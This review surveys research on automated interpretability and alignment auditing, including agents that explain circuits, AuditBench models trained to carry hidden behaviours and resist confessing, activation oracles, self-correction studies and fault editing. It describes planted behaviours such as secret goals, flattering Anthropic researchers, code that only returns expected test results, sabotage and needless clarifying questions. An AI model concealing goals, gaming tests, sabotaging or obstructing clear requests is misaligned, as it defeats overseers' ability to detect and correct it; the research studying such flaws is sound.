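An agent graded against a published explanation can lose marks for a correct answer, because the explanation may be wrong or incomplete. Earlier work had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

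The language model may also have read the answer during training. When asked directly, without running experiments, Claude listed the components of the "Mary and John" circuit and their functions. During the analysis, it never mentioned that it recognised the task, and it mostly used different terms from the original paper. For another circuit, it could guess an algorithm similar to the published one from the task alone.

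To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy dropped substantially only when more than 70% of the results were shuffled. The drop shows that memory can't account for all of the agent's accuracy. With less shuffling, accuracy may have held steady because the agent relied on memory or because it could still detect the real pattern.

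Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. An attention head has one set of weights that determines which words it attends to (KQ) and another that determines what information it passes on (OV). The researchers swap each set separately and measure how far the model's next-word probabilities move, using a standard distance called the Jensen–Shannon distance, D. The distance between two heads is then

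dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (D after swapping KQ + D after swapping OV).

A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. A head's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, so a head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. On the five tasks tested, the average score over a circuit's heads was between 0.02 and 0.21 for the published groupings, between −0.28 and −0.18 for random groupings, and between −0.13 and 0.07 for the agent's groupings. The one-shot system's scores were similar to the agent's. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones.

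An agent that recalls a grouping from memory is unlikely to score well on this measure unless the grouping is right, and the measure can show that a published grouping is poor. But it ignores the agent's descriptions of the groups, so an agent that correctly groups the heads that copy names but says they detect punctuation still gets a full score. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

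### From a doctor's question to a correction

A doctor who doubts a model's advice doesn't want a list of attention heads. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) is a research agenda for a system that would let such an expert question a model in ordinary language and have its mistakes corrected. It has eight stages, most of which could build on existing tools:

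| Stage | What the system would do | Existing tools it could use |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Turn "Why did you advise against surgery?" into possible mechanisms | Language models |
| Localisation | Find the components responsible for this answer | Circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, transcoders |
| Testing | Try cases that separate rival hypotheses | Ablation, activation patching |
| Explanation | Describe the result in medical terms | Automatic feature labels |
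| Correction | Choose a change and apply it permanently | Steering, fact editing, concept erasure |
| Verification | Check that the fault is gone and nothing else broke | Capability benchmarks |
| False statements | Detect answers that are confident but wrong | Classifiers on activations |
| Robustness | Check that prompts or further training can't undo the fix | Adversarial prompts |

The pipeline as a whole and the agent that would choose among these tools are proposals. The agenda describes experiments to run and reports no results.

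The testing stage is meant to establish what a component represents. For example, a component that responds to a patient's age of 72 may represent age, or it may represent risk in general. If it represents risk, removing it would also remove legitimate medical reasoning. To distinguish the two, the agent would try a young patient with many risk factors and an old one with few.

In another of Barez's examples, a doctor learns that hair colour influenced a recommendation about surgery and asks the system to remove that influence. The system uses an "investigator" model, trained to answer questions about the medical model's activations. It trains the medical model until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour matters, then verifies the repair by asking the investigator again on test cases. This check is weak because the training may have changed the activations in a way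 that makes the investigator answer wrongly while hair colour still affects the advice. Changing only the hair colour in the patient's record and checking whether the advice changes would be a more independent test. The agenda's verification stage does include tests of behaviour on varied patients.

The standard of correctness would be the expert's judgement, which can be wrong. In the agenda's example, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the agenda presents jet lag as the more rational diagnosis. But breathlessness after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lungs. Permanently correcting the model towards jet lag would make it more dangerous for every later patient.

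Barez proposes to evaluate such a system by planting known defects in models, including hidden triggers, demographic biases and false facts. Researchers have already evaluated other agents this way.

### Auditing agents and planted flaws

An auditing agent looks for unwanted behaviour in a model, with or without access to the model's internals. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes three such agents.

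The first agent investigates a model freely, using conversation, searches of its training data and interpretability tools. Anthropic tested it on a model trained to have a goal and keep it secret. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to these successes. The researchers also used the same model while developing the agent, so its success rates may be lower on new cases.

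Another agent builds tests for a behaviour that a person names. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing tools on a much larger set of models. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to users who are researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. This is a fault in the mechanism, because the user's employer shouldn't affect the feedback.

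The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or those examples plus confessions as examples of what to avoid. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditing agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if a language model judged any of them to be right. Each combination of tool and model had 16 attempts. These are some of the average success rates:

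| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Agent fixes the start of the model's reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
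| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools, which didn't read the model's internals, helped because another language model generated varied prompts automatically. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the raw-text tool, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of attempts. The tool that writes the user's next message was decisive for the model that favours Anthropic researchers. That model kept writing messages from users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

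Tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. On the hardest models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

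A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call a tool-to-agent gap. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. In another case, the model's planted behaviour was to write code that merely returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

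The scoring also doesn't penalize false alarms. An agent that reports one real fault and nine false ones gets the same score as an agent that reports only the real one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included benign models in their test. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide, and labelling the five models by coin flip would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right.

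### Do activation oracles help?

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so an agent could ask it what the other model is hiding. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that on three tests with secret-keeping models, an oracle beat the other tools that read internals, and on two of the three it matched or beat the best methods that don't.

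In AuditBench, oracles were among the best tools of this kind, but the agent did better with one than without it on only 8 of the 14 behaviours. If the oracle were useless, the agent would still do better on about 7 by chance. The oracle made a large difference in some cases. One behaviour was scepticism of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific laws. Among the easiest models to audit, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with plain chat and 14 of 16 with the oracle.

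An oracle can answer correctly without reading anything hidden, a problem that *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls text inversion. The oracle recovers the words near the activation and paraphrases them, so an agent learns nothing it couldn't have learned from the text. The paper also found that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made things up when pressed for details.

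Comparing an activation oracle with a model that reads only the text can show whether the oracle adds anything. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle needed activations from about 20 tokens to match such a baseline, and did better with 50. A copy of the model trained on the text instead of the activations performed about as well as the oracle, but the researchers are too unsure of this result to treat it as strong evidence.

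### Flaws that nobody planted

Planted flaws let researchers count an agent's successes, but they may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow training used to plant flaws changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas an ordinary flaw may be more diffuse. In their results, the success rate on one type of model was a poor guide to the rate on another. The average over all tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest type to 22.2% on the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same.

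Researchers who plant a flaw also have a clean model from before they planted it. An oracle normally starts as a copy of a clean model. *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe...* tested oracles trained from models that already had a planted quirk. These oracles rarely identified the quirk. If a flaw arises early in training, there may be no clean version to start from.

CHIVE, a system developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme, searches for unexpected behaviours that nobody planted and then explains them by experiment. An agent changes one thing in the prompt, collects 30 responses, and checks whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. Because these edits are interventions on the input, their results can be used to judge whether an explanation is correct, even if nobody knew about the flaw in advance. With 30 responses to each version of the prompt, the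 frequency of a behaviour that occurs about half the time has to change by roughly 25 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

The researchers then asked other agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools that read activations did no better than agents that only read the conversation. Interpretability tools were key in the 2025 result, but the task there was to find a hidden goal, so the two results don't conflict. Together, they suggest that success with such tools on planted flaws is weak evidence that they will help with real ones.

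Auditing agents have found some behaviour that nobody had planted. Anthropic's conversational agent noticed that Claude 4 models could drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. Such discoveries don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many other behaviours the agent missed. Benchmarks can even penalise such discoveries. Llama had quirks of its own before Sheshadri and colleagues trained it, and an agent that reported one of those instead of the planted behaviour would have failed.

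## Whether a system can find its own causal faults

A system that could find its own faults might not need an auditing agent to examine it from outside, but it would have two different tasks. One is to find errors in its beliefs about the world. A robot that wrongly believes that red shelves make packages fall can discover the error by moving packages and counting falls, without any information about its own circuits. The other task is to find errors in its own mechanism, which accurate forecasts can hide. This requires information about its own computation. A language model normally gets little of that information, because its input is text that doesn't record which features were active when the model gave an answer.

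### Errors outside the hypothesis space

In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) argues that current systems can't correct some of their errors however long they train. He distinguishes explicit errors, which are observable failures such as a robot falling over when it tries to sit down, from implicit errors, which are flaws in a system's representations, heuristics or world model. An implicit error stays hidden until the system acts on it, and can then cause many different explicit errors. In the warehouse example, the false arrow is an implicit error, hidden until somebody removes the red shelves and just as many packages fall as before.

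The argument depends on the idea of a hypothesis space, the set of models or explanations that a system is able to represent and compare. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A network's architecture, its vocabulary and the longest text it can take in together fix a hypothesis space.
2. Training changes the weights, which selects a different member of this space but adds no new ones. Extra computation while the network answers only changes how it draws its output from the member already selected.
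3. Some errors are impossible to correct within a given space, because the space can't express the hypothesis that would correct them.
4. These errors therefore stay unreachable until something changes the space. Unless the system can modify itself, the change has to come from outside, usually from an engineer.

For a language model, Thomas writes the space as

H(A, V, L) = {p_θ(next token | preceding tokens) : θ ∈ Θ(A)},

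where A is the architecture, V the vocabulary, L the maximum length and θ the weights. He compares such a model to a pocket calculator. A calculator that works strictly from left to right gives 20 for 2 + 3 × 4, and no sequence of key presses will teach it to multiply first.

Suppose a program in the warehouse example can represent only two variables, shelf colour and falls, with or without an arrow from the first to the second. The coin-flip test refutes the model with the arrow, but the model without it can't explain why packages on red shelves fell four times as often before the experiment. Together, these results rule out every hypothesis the program can represent. It can detect that something is wrong, but more data won't help it identify the dock as the cause, because it can't represent a hidden common cause.

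A system can therefore detect a fault even when it can't correct it. Thomas makes a similar point about invariant risk minimisation, a training method for finding invariant relations. The method can show that a supposedly stable relation isn't stable, but it can't supply a replacement mechanism.

### Missing hypotheses or missing data?

The first premise is true, but it may exclude very little for a large network, which can approximate almost any function of its inputs. Suppose a network receives the shelf colour and whether a coin flip decided it. The correct forecasts are 0.64 and 0.16 for ordinary packages and 0.40 for both colours after a coin flip, and even a small network can represent these four forecasts. If the network was trained only on ordinary packages, its training data doesn't determine the forecasts for coin flips, and it may well give 0.64 and 0.16 there too. That error would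 come from missing data, because a month of coin-flip data would correct it without any change to the hypothesis space.

Thomas also calls errors of this kind unreachable. He uses the word both for errors that passive data don't show and for errors that no amount of data can correct because the system can't express the right conjecture. Fixing the first requires an experiment, and fixing the second requires a new variable, input or module.

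His formal results mostly concern the first problem. He cites a proof that even arbitrarily expressive neural networks can't, in general, learn the effects of interventions from passive data alone.

Some limits on what a model can express are real, though. A network whose only input is shelf colour can give at most two different forecasts, so it can't forecast 0.7 for busy periods and 0.1 for quiet ones without another input. A third possibility is that the hypothesis space contains the right hypothesis and the data support it, but training doesn't find it. The transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law of gravity may be an example.

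The inference from a closed network to a closed system is more doubtful. Thomas lists external memory among the changes that alter a hypothesis space. An agent that keeps notes, writes programs and runs experiments can add a column for dock traffic to its records, write a model with a hidden cause and test it. A general programming language can express any computable model, within limits of time and memory. Thomas could reply that this larger space is also fixed, because an engineer gave the agent its notebook and programming language, but the practical question would still be whether the agent thinks of the right model.

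Writing a hypothesis down also doesn't change the weights. An agent might record that dock traffic causes falls and still forecast from shelf colour whenever it doesn't consult its notes. Notes can therefore correct the beliefs an agent states and uses in planning while a fault in its network remains.

Thomas also warns against crediting a model with discoveries that its user made. In a long conversation, the user chooses the questions, rejects bad answers and builds on good ones, so the conversation can improve steadily even though the model's weights never change. A fair test of whether a system can find its own errors has to exclude this kind of help.

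### What locality and independent mechanisms would add

Thomas proposes structural principles that are meant to make errors easier to find and correct. One is the Locality–Autonomy Principle. Let X be a variable whose mechanism has the parameters θ, and let M be the mechanism of some other variable that X does not influence, directly or indirectly. In the simplest case, the principle requires that

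∂M/∂X = 0 and ∂M/∂θ = 0.

The first equation means that changing X does not affect M, and the second means that changing how X comes about does not affect M either. Another principle, independent causal mechanisms, is that the way causes produce an effect is separate from the process that generates the causes. For example, the manager's rule for choosing shelves should be unrelated to how vibration makes packages fall.

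If a network met these conditions, an engineer or the system itself could replace a wrong mechanism without damaging the others. A program could also look for violations by slightly changing the parameters of one mechanism and checking whether unrelated outputs change. Thomas expects many violations in ordinary networks, because he thinks standard training splits single concepts into disconnected pieces and mixes different concepts in the same weights.

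A model that satisfies the Locality–Autonomy Principle is easier to correct, but its arrows can still be wrong. The single-arrow warehouse model is an example. It has one equation for shelf colour and one for falls, and changing the parameters of either doesn't change the other.

Independent mechanisms can provide some evidence about the arrows if conditions change. When the dock went from busy 50% of the time to 80%, the share of packages on red shelves rose from 50% to 74%, and the fall rate on those shelves rose from 0.64 to about 0.68. If red shelves caused falls through an independent mechanism, putting more packages on them would not change their fall rate. The joint change is a reason to suspect a hidden cause, although something else might have happened to the shelves at the same time. Thomas acknowledges that independence often fails in nature, for instance in feedback control, where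 a controller sets the causes in response to the effects. He conjectures that adding the missing mechanism to the model usually, but not always, restores independence.

So far, the programme is theoretical, and the first paper contains no experiments. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) develops a formal version in which each mechanism is an "energy" function that is lowest when a certain constraint holds. An intervention replaces one of these functions, and the model then settles into a new state of minimum energy. Under mild conditions, this gives the same answers as a structural causal model. Thomas leaves demonstrations to future work, so nobody has yet shown that a system built on these principles finds more of its own errors.

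### Correcting answers without outside feedback

Most experiments with existing systems concern wrong answers, not causal faults. They are still relevant, because a system that can't tell when its answers are wrong is unlikely to notice the false beliefs behind them. In intrinsic self-correction, a language model reviews its own answer and may revise it, without help from people, tools or other models.

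In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked each model to answer a question, criticise its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. This usually made the answers worse. Earlier studies had reported large gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The table shows accuracy in per cent under both procedures, on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

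| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds without help | Correct answer decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The last column provides little evidence about self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had made up to two random guesses among the untried options whenever its answer was wrong, it would have corrected half of its errors and reached 87.9%. GPT-4 would have reached 91% by guessing in the same way, more than it achieved by reviewing its answers.

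When GPT-3.5 tried to correct its own answers on GSM8K, it kept them about three quarters of the time. It changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't properly judge whether their reasoning is correct. They also traced one reported gain from self-correction, in a constrained writing task, to a poor first prompt that was less informative than the instructions for revision. With a better first prompt, the score was 81.8 without self-correction and 75.1 with it.

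These models are now old, and the results for newer ones are more favourable. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on tasks that differ in how easily a model can check an answer. Answers were easiest to check in SAT, where the model has to choose which variables in a logical formula are true so that the whole formula is true. A solution can be very hard to find, but checking one is mechanical. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on SAT from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. On average, it removed about two thirds of the initial errors.

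Other tasks gave smaller and less consistent gains. On the multiple-choice part of a difficult reasoning benchmark, Claude Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. On SAT, no model changed more than 2.1% from right to wrong. Within the reasoning benchmark, self-correction tended to help more on the types of question that two language models rated as easier to check. In the word game Codenames, where a turn has many acceptable clues rather than one correct clue, Claude Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell.

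Stav and colleagues didn't compare self-correction with other ways of using the same amount of computation, such as answering several times and taking a vote. Some of the gain may therefore come from making a second attempt, whether or not the model found its mistake. But the low rate of spoiled answers on SAT suggests that the models could usually recognise a correct solution.

Smaller models seem to benefit less from self-feedback. *Beyond Output Critique* describes self-feedback methods as brittle and mostly suited to large models that already reason well. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small language models, points out that a model that fails to improve even with access to the right answers will also fail without them.

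Models can also correct themselves before they finish an answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into models' chains of thought. A range of open-weight models corrected the errors in the text that followed, sometimes without pointing them out. However, inserted errors are often ones the model wouldn't have made, so it may assign them a lower probability than errors that follow from its own false beliefs.

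Causal beliefs are usually harder to check than SAT solutions. Neither rereading the sentence "red shelves make packages fall" nor comparing it with passive records reveals that it is false. A system with experimental results is better able to detect the error, but it also has to act on those results.

### Noticing a conflict and keeping the hypothesis

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng et al., 2026) studies agents that can run experiments. In one of its benchmarks, NewtonBench, an agent has to discover an altered law of physics. To find an altered law of gravity, for example, the agent chooses two masses and a distance, receives the force between them, and eventually submits a formula. In another benchmark, the agent has to find the law that determines the speed of a chemical reaction.

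The researchers first examined failed runs by a simple agent built on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and sorted the errors into four types:

- claims that the agent's own data didn't support
- a search confined to too few hypotheses
- failure to revise a belief despite recognising conflicting evidence
- mistakes in carrying out a sound idea, such as a wrongly copied formula

Failure to revise made up roughly a quarter of the failures on both benchmarks. In these cases, the agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. A limited hypothesis space or missing data alone doesn't easily explain this, because the agent could write any formula and already had evidence against its hypothesis.

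Narrow searches, the most common problem on the chemistry benchmark, fit Thomas's account better. But they don't show that the agent couldn't express the right law, since it may not have tried that law.

Yu and colleagues then added EpiCompass, which keeps an explicit record of hypotheses and evidence. Each hypothesis is a small program. After every experiment, EpiCompass runs the existing hypotheses on all the data so far and labels each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The language model uses these labels to divide its confidence among the hypotheses. When it needs a new hypothesis, it writes four candidates and picks one based on how well it fits the evidence and whether it opens a new direction. The agent must review the whole record before it submits its final answer.

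With EpiCompass, accuracy on NewtonBench rose from 46.6% to 60.9% without any change to the model's weights. The share of runs with a failure to revise fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. The share with unsupported claims fell from 25.1% to 19.8%, and the share with overly narrow searches fell from 16.9% to 14.8%. Of these three drops, only the one in failures to revise is larger than chance would easily produce with 243 runs, and not by much.

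Removing the step that updates the agent's confidence lowered accuracy from 60.9% to 57.7% on NewtonBench and from 79.0% to 67.9% on the chemistry benchmark. An external record can therefore help an agent use evidence it already has. It seems to help less with thinking of new hypotheses, which Thomas considers the most important part. The detailed error analysis covers one small model, and stronger models may fail in other ways.

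### Asking a network about itself, or letting it experiment

None of these experiments tests whether a system can find faults in its own mechanism. The simplest approach would be to ask it. Introspection here means that a system's report about an internal state depends on that state and isn't just a guess from its visible behaviour. A model's explanation that it forecast a fall because the dock was busy may only be a reason that people would find plausible. Yu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues showing that a language model's stated reasoning may not be the reasoning behind its answer.

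A researcher could test such a report by changing the network's internal record of shelf colour and checking whether the forecast changes. If it does, but the model still reports using only the dock, the report is wrong. The report would also have to be more accurate than the guess of a second model that had seen only the text, the same comparison that exposed weak activation oracles.

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) replaces self-reports with experiments. In what he calls self-interventional learning, a system switches off its own parts, observes the effects, and learns to predict what would happen if it switched off others. His test network had 24 parts with known roles that the learner couldn't see. Some were essential, some worked only in pairs, and some were backups for each other.

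The effect of switching off a set of parts is

C = (average squared change in the output probability) / (variance of the original output probability).

Single effects don't reveal backups, so the learner also tests pairs. For parts i and j, it computes

J = C(i and j) − C(i) − C(j).

Suppose two components back each other up. Switching off either one has an effect of 0.01, because the other takes over, but switching off both has an effect of 0.30. Then J = 0.30 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.28, and this large positive value shows that the two components do the same job.

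The learner always tested all 24 parts individually. After it had also tested 4 of the 276 possible pairs, its average error on the untested pairs was 0.034. After 56 pairs, the error fell to 0.015, and the correlation between the predicted and true rankings rose from 0.63 to 0.88. In another experiment, Tomaszewski shuffled the results among the tested pairs, and the error rose from 0.014 to 0.074. The learner had therefore learned what particular parts do, not only how large effects tend to be.

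It did much worse on some kinds of structure. In a set of 60 backup pairs, it correctly predicted a positive J for 58, but for parts that work only together it got the sign right 18% of the time. Its predictions also helped it choose which parts to switch off to do the least damage. On a scale where 0 is the best available choice and 1 the worst, it scored 0.26, compared with 0.38 for random choices. But adding up the single effects scored 0.29, which wasn't significantly different from 0.26.

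"Experimenting on themselves" overstates what happened. The network was a small artificial circuit, and the learner was a separate statistical model that a program trained on a table of results. The combined system gained information about the network, but the network's own computation didn't use it. In related work on trained image networks, a learned model of this kind chose repairs better than direct trials did on a simple data set, but not on a harder one.

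Predicting the effects of damage is also different from finding a fault. If a warehouse network switches off its colour feature and its forecasts change, it can detect that it relies on shelf colour. Whether that reliance is a fault depends on what its designers intended, which the network can't find by examining its own parts unless somebody has encoded that intention in them.

### When the checker has the same fault

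A second check helps most when it fails in different cases from the first. The probability that two checks both miss a fault is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses).

Two detectors that each miss 30% of faults will together miss 9% if they fail independently. If the second is a copy that misses exactly the same faults as the first, together they still miss 30%.

Real models fall in between. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer school mathematics problems several times and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 76.7% with one answer to 88.2% with nine, because many errors were slips that other runs didn't repeat. Three copies that debated their answers also gave nine responses in total, but reached only 83.0%. Voting can't remove an error that most runs share. Nine copies of a model with the false arrow would all forecast 0.64 for a package that somebody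 puts on a red shelf, and their agreement would look like evidence that the forecast was right.

Training the checker for its job doesn't necessarily help, as the activation oracles built from models with planted quirks showed.

A checker with the same false belief can still detect the fault if the evidence doesn't depend on that belief. Comparing the false-arrow model's forecasts with the results of the coin-flip test doesn't require a correct belief about shelves. SAT works for a similar reason, because checking a solution uses different steps from finding one. EpiCompass partly provides this kind of check by running each hypothesis on the recorded data.

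An independent check becomes more important when the system also decides which evidence to collect. Yu and colleagues tested an agent that designs experiments to refute its own hypothesis and learns whether the hypothesis passed. On the chemistry benchmark, this raised accuracy from 64.2% to 75.3% with one language model but lowered it from 87.7% to 70.4% with a stronger one. They don't explain the drop, but correct hypotheses may have failed badly designed tests.

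In the warehouse, the robot's false belief can also prevent it from collecting the right evidence. Suppose it stops using red shelves, expecting a fall rate of 0.16, but gets 0.40. Its implicit error has become explicit. It may conclude that something has made all the shelves worse and that red ones would now be even more dangerous. As long as it avoids red shelves, it collects no data that could disprove this. If a manager insists that a random tenth of the packages go on red shelves anyway, the robot can count the falls itself and will find the same rate there.

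## Whether locating a fault helps to repair it

A robot can detect that its forecasts are wrong by counting the falls on both kinds of shelf, but something still has to correct them. Whether one must find a fault in a neural network before fixing it depends on what "finding" means.

Suppose engineers train the robot's forecasting network further on a month of coin-flip records. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights until shelf colour hardly affects the forecast. To choose the experiment, the engineers had to know which relation was wrong, but not which weights carried it. Conversely, they may find the feature for shelf colour and switch it off, but see no improvement because a backup feature takes over.

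The usual argument for locating a fault inside the network first is that the repair then does less damage to the rest of the network. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), a research group's overview of its own work, describes IRepair, which concentrates a repair on the part of a language model most responsible for an error. In a test on toxic output, IRepair worked better than the standard approach and disturbed the rest of the model far less. But other experiments have found little connection between where a behaviour seems to be located and where a change works best.

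### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

The best-known of these experiments is by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a language model stores a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model continues with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that encode "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few adjacent layers and measures how much of the loss this recovers:

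tracing effect = (P restored − P noised) / (P original − P noised).

If restoring some layers brings the probability back to 0.462, their tracing effect is 0.5.

Averaged over many facts, the effect is largest in the early layers. This result motivated ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix in one layer, by default layer 6 of the 28 in the model GPT-J. But the effect varies widely between facts, and many seemed to be stored in other layers. If location matters, ROME should work better at layer 6 for the facts that tracing finds there.

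Hase and colleagues tested whether locating a fact in a model helps to edit it, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At each of nine layers, they used ROME to replace the true answer with a false one, and measured the increase in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. The average was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

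ROME works almost everywhere, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. The researchers also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Layer choice explained only 58.5% of the variance on average across these, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on an artificial task designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise.

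Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Information accumulates from layer to layer, so an edit in one place can override what other layers contribute. They admit this is puzzling, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it.

Tracing still has some use despite this result. It correctly identified the last word of the subject ("Needle") as an important position, and ROME works better on average there than at other words. The experiments also covered only short factual statements in English and two fairly small models.

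### Overriding a fact or removing it

An edit that overrides a fact may leave the original record in place. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), a direct reply to Hase and colleagues, argues that the value of localisation depends on the method used. Some parts of a network supply a fact, while others convert it into the requested form of answer. Methods that trace the output tend to find the parts that convert it. Changing those parts removes the fact from one type of answer, but a differently worded question can still elicit it, and a little retraining can restore the original answer. Edits confined to the parts that supply the fact were more robust to both rewording and retraining.

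This reply uses a different measure of success. Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether an edit produced the new answer, and edits to many different layers can do that. Location seems to matter more if the aim is to make the old answer unavailable.

Later researchers have also been more cautious about using tracing to guide edits. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that write by filling in blanks rather than adding one word after another. The layers that tracing identified and the layers where editing worked best were both in the early-to-middle range, but they didn't match exactly, so Park and Jo chose where to edit by trying different layers and measuring the results.

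A successful edit is also weak evidence that the edited location is the right one. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Probes picked out 16 heads that seemed to encode it. A simple edit worked much better at these heads than at random ones, which looks like good evidence that the probes had found the right heads.

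Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training the whole model, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them were each enough alone. None of the 5 had stood out in the probes. A successful repair where a detector reports a fault therefore does little to confirm that the fault is there.

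### The same correction in a few layers and in all of them

Applying the same correction with and without locating the fault tests whether location helps. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) reports such a test on AI agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, an agent told to send the draft addressed to Sam asks which draft the user means, even though only one draft is addressed to Sam. This is a fault in the mechanism, because whether the agent asks should depend on whether the request is ambiguous.

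In each of five models, the researchers found a direction in the activations that controlled whether the model asked a question or acted. Changing it turned 72% to 100% of unnecessary questions into actions, while changing random directions turned almost none. They then trained two versions of each model on the same corrected examples. Training could change only the layers around the located direction in one version and all layers in the other. To pass, a version had to at least halve the number of times a simulated supervisor stepped in and keep nearly all of the legitimate questions, among other criteria.

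| Model | Questions removed by changing the direction | Training in the located layers | Training in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | Passed in all three runs | Lost too many legitimate questions in all three |
| gemma-2-2b | 83% | Collapsed into one behaviour for all requests | Passed |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | Collapsed in the same way | Passed in two of three runs |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | Lost too many legitimate questions | Passed |
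| Phi-4 | 100% | Passed or failed depending on the run | Passed |

Confining the repair to the located layers was clearly better for one model and worse for three. The strength of the located direction didn't predict whether this would help, since it was nearly as strong in Mistral-Nemo as in Qwen. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down a rule for predicting the outcome, and later a revised one, before testing them on new models, but both rules failed.

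Localisation was more useful for choosing the type of repair. When agents asked for clarification of clear requests, the activations in four of the five models correctly represented the request as unambiguous. Changing this representation in two of them made almost no difference to the decision to ask. The natural repair, training those models to recognise ambiguity better, would have targeted something that already worked.

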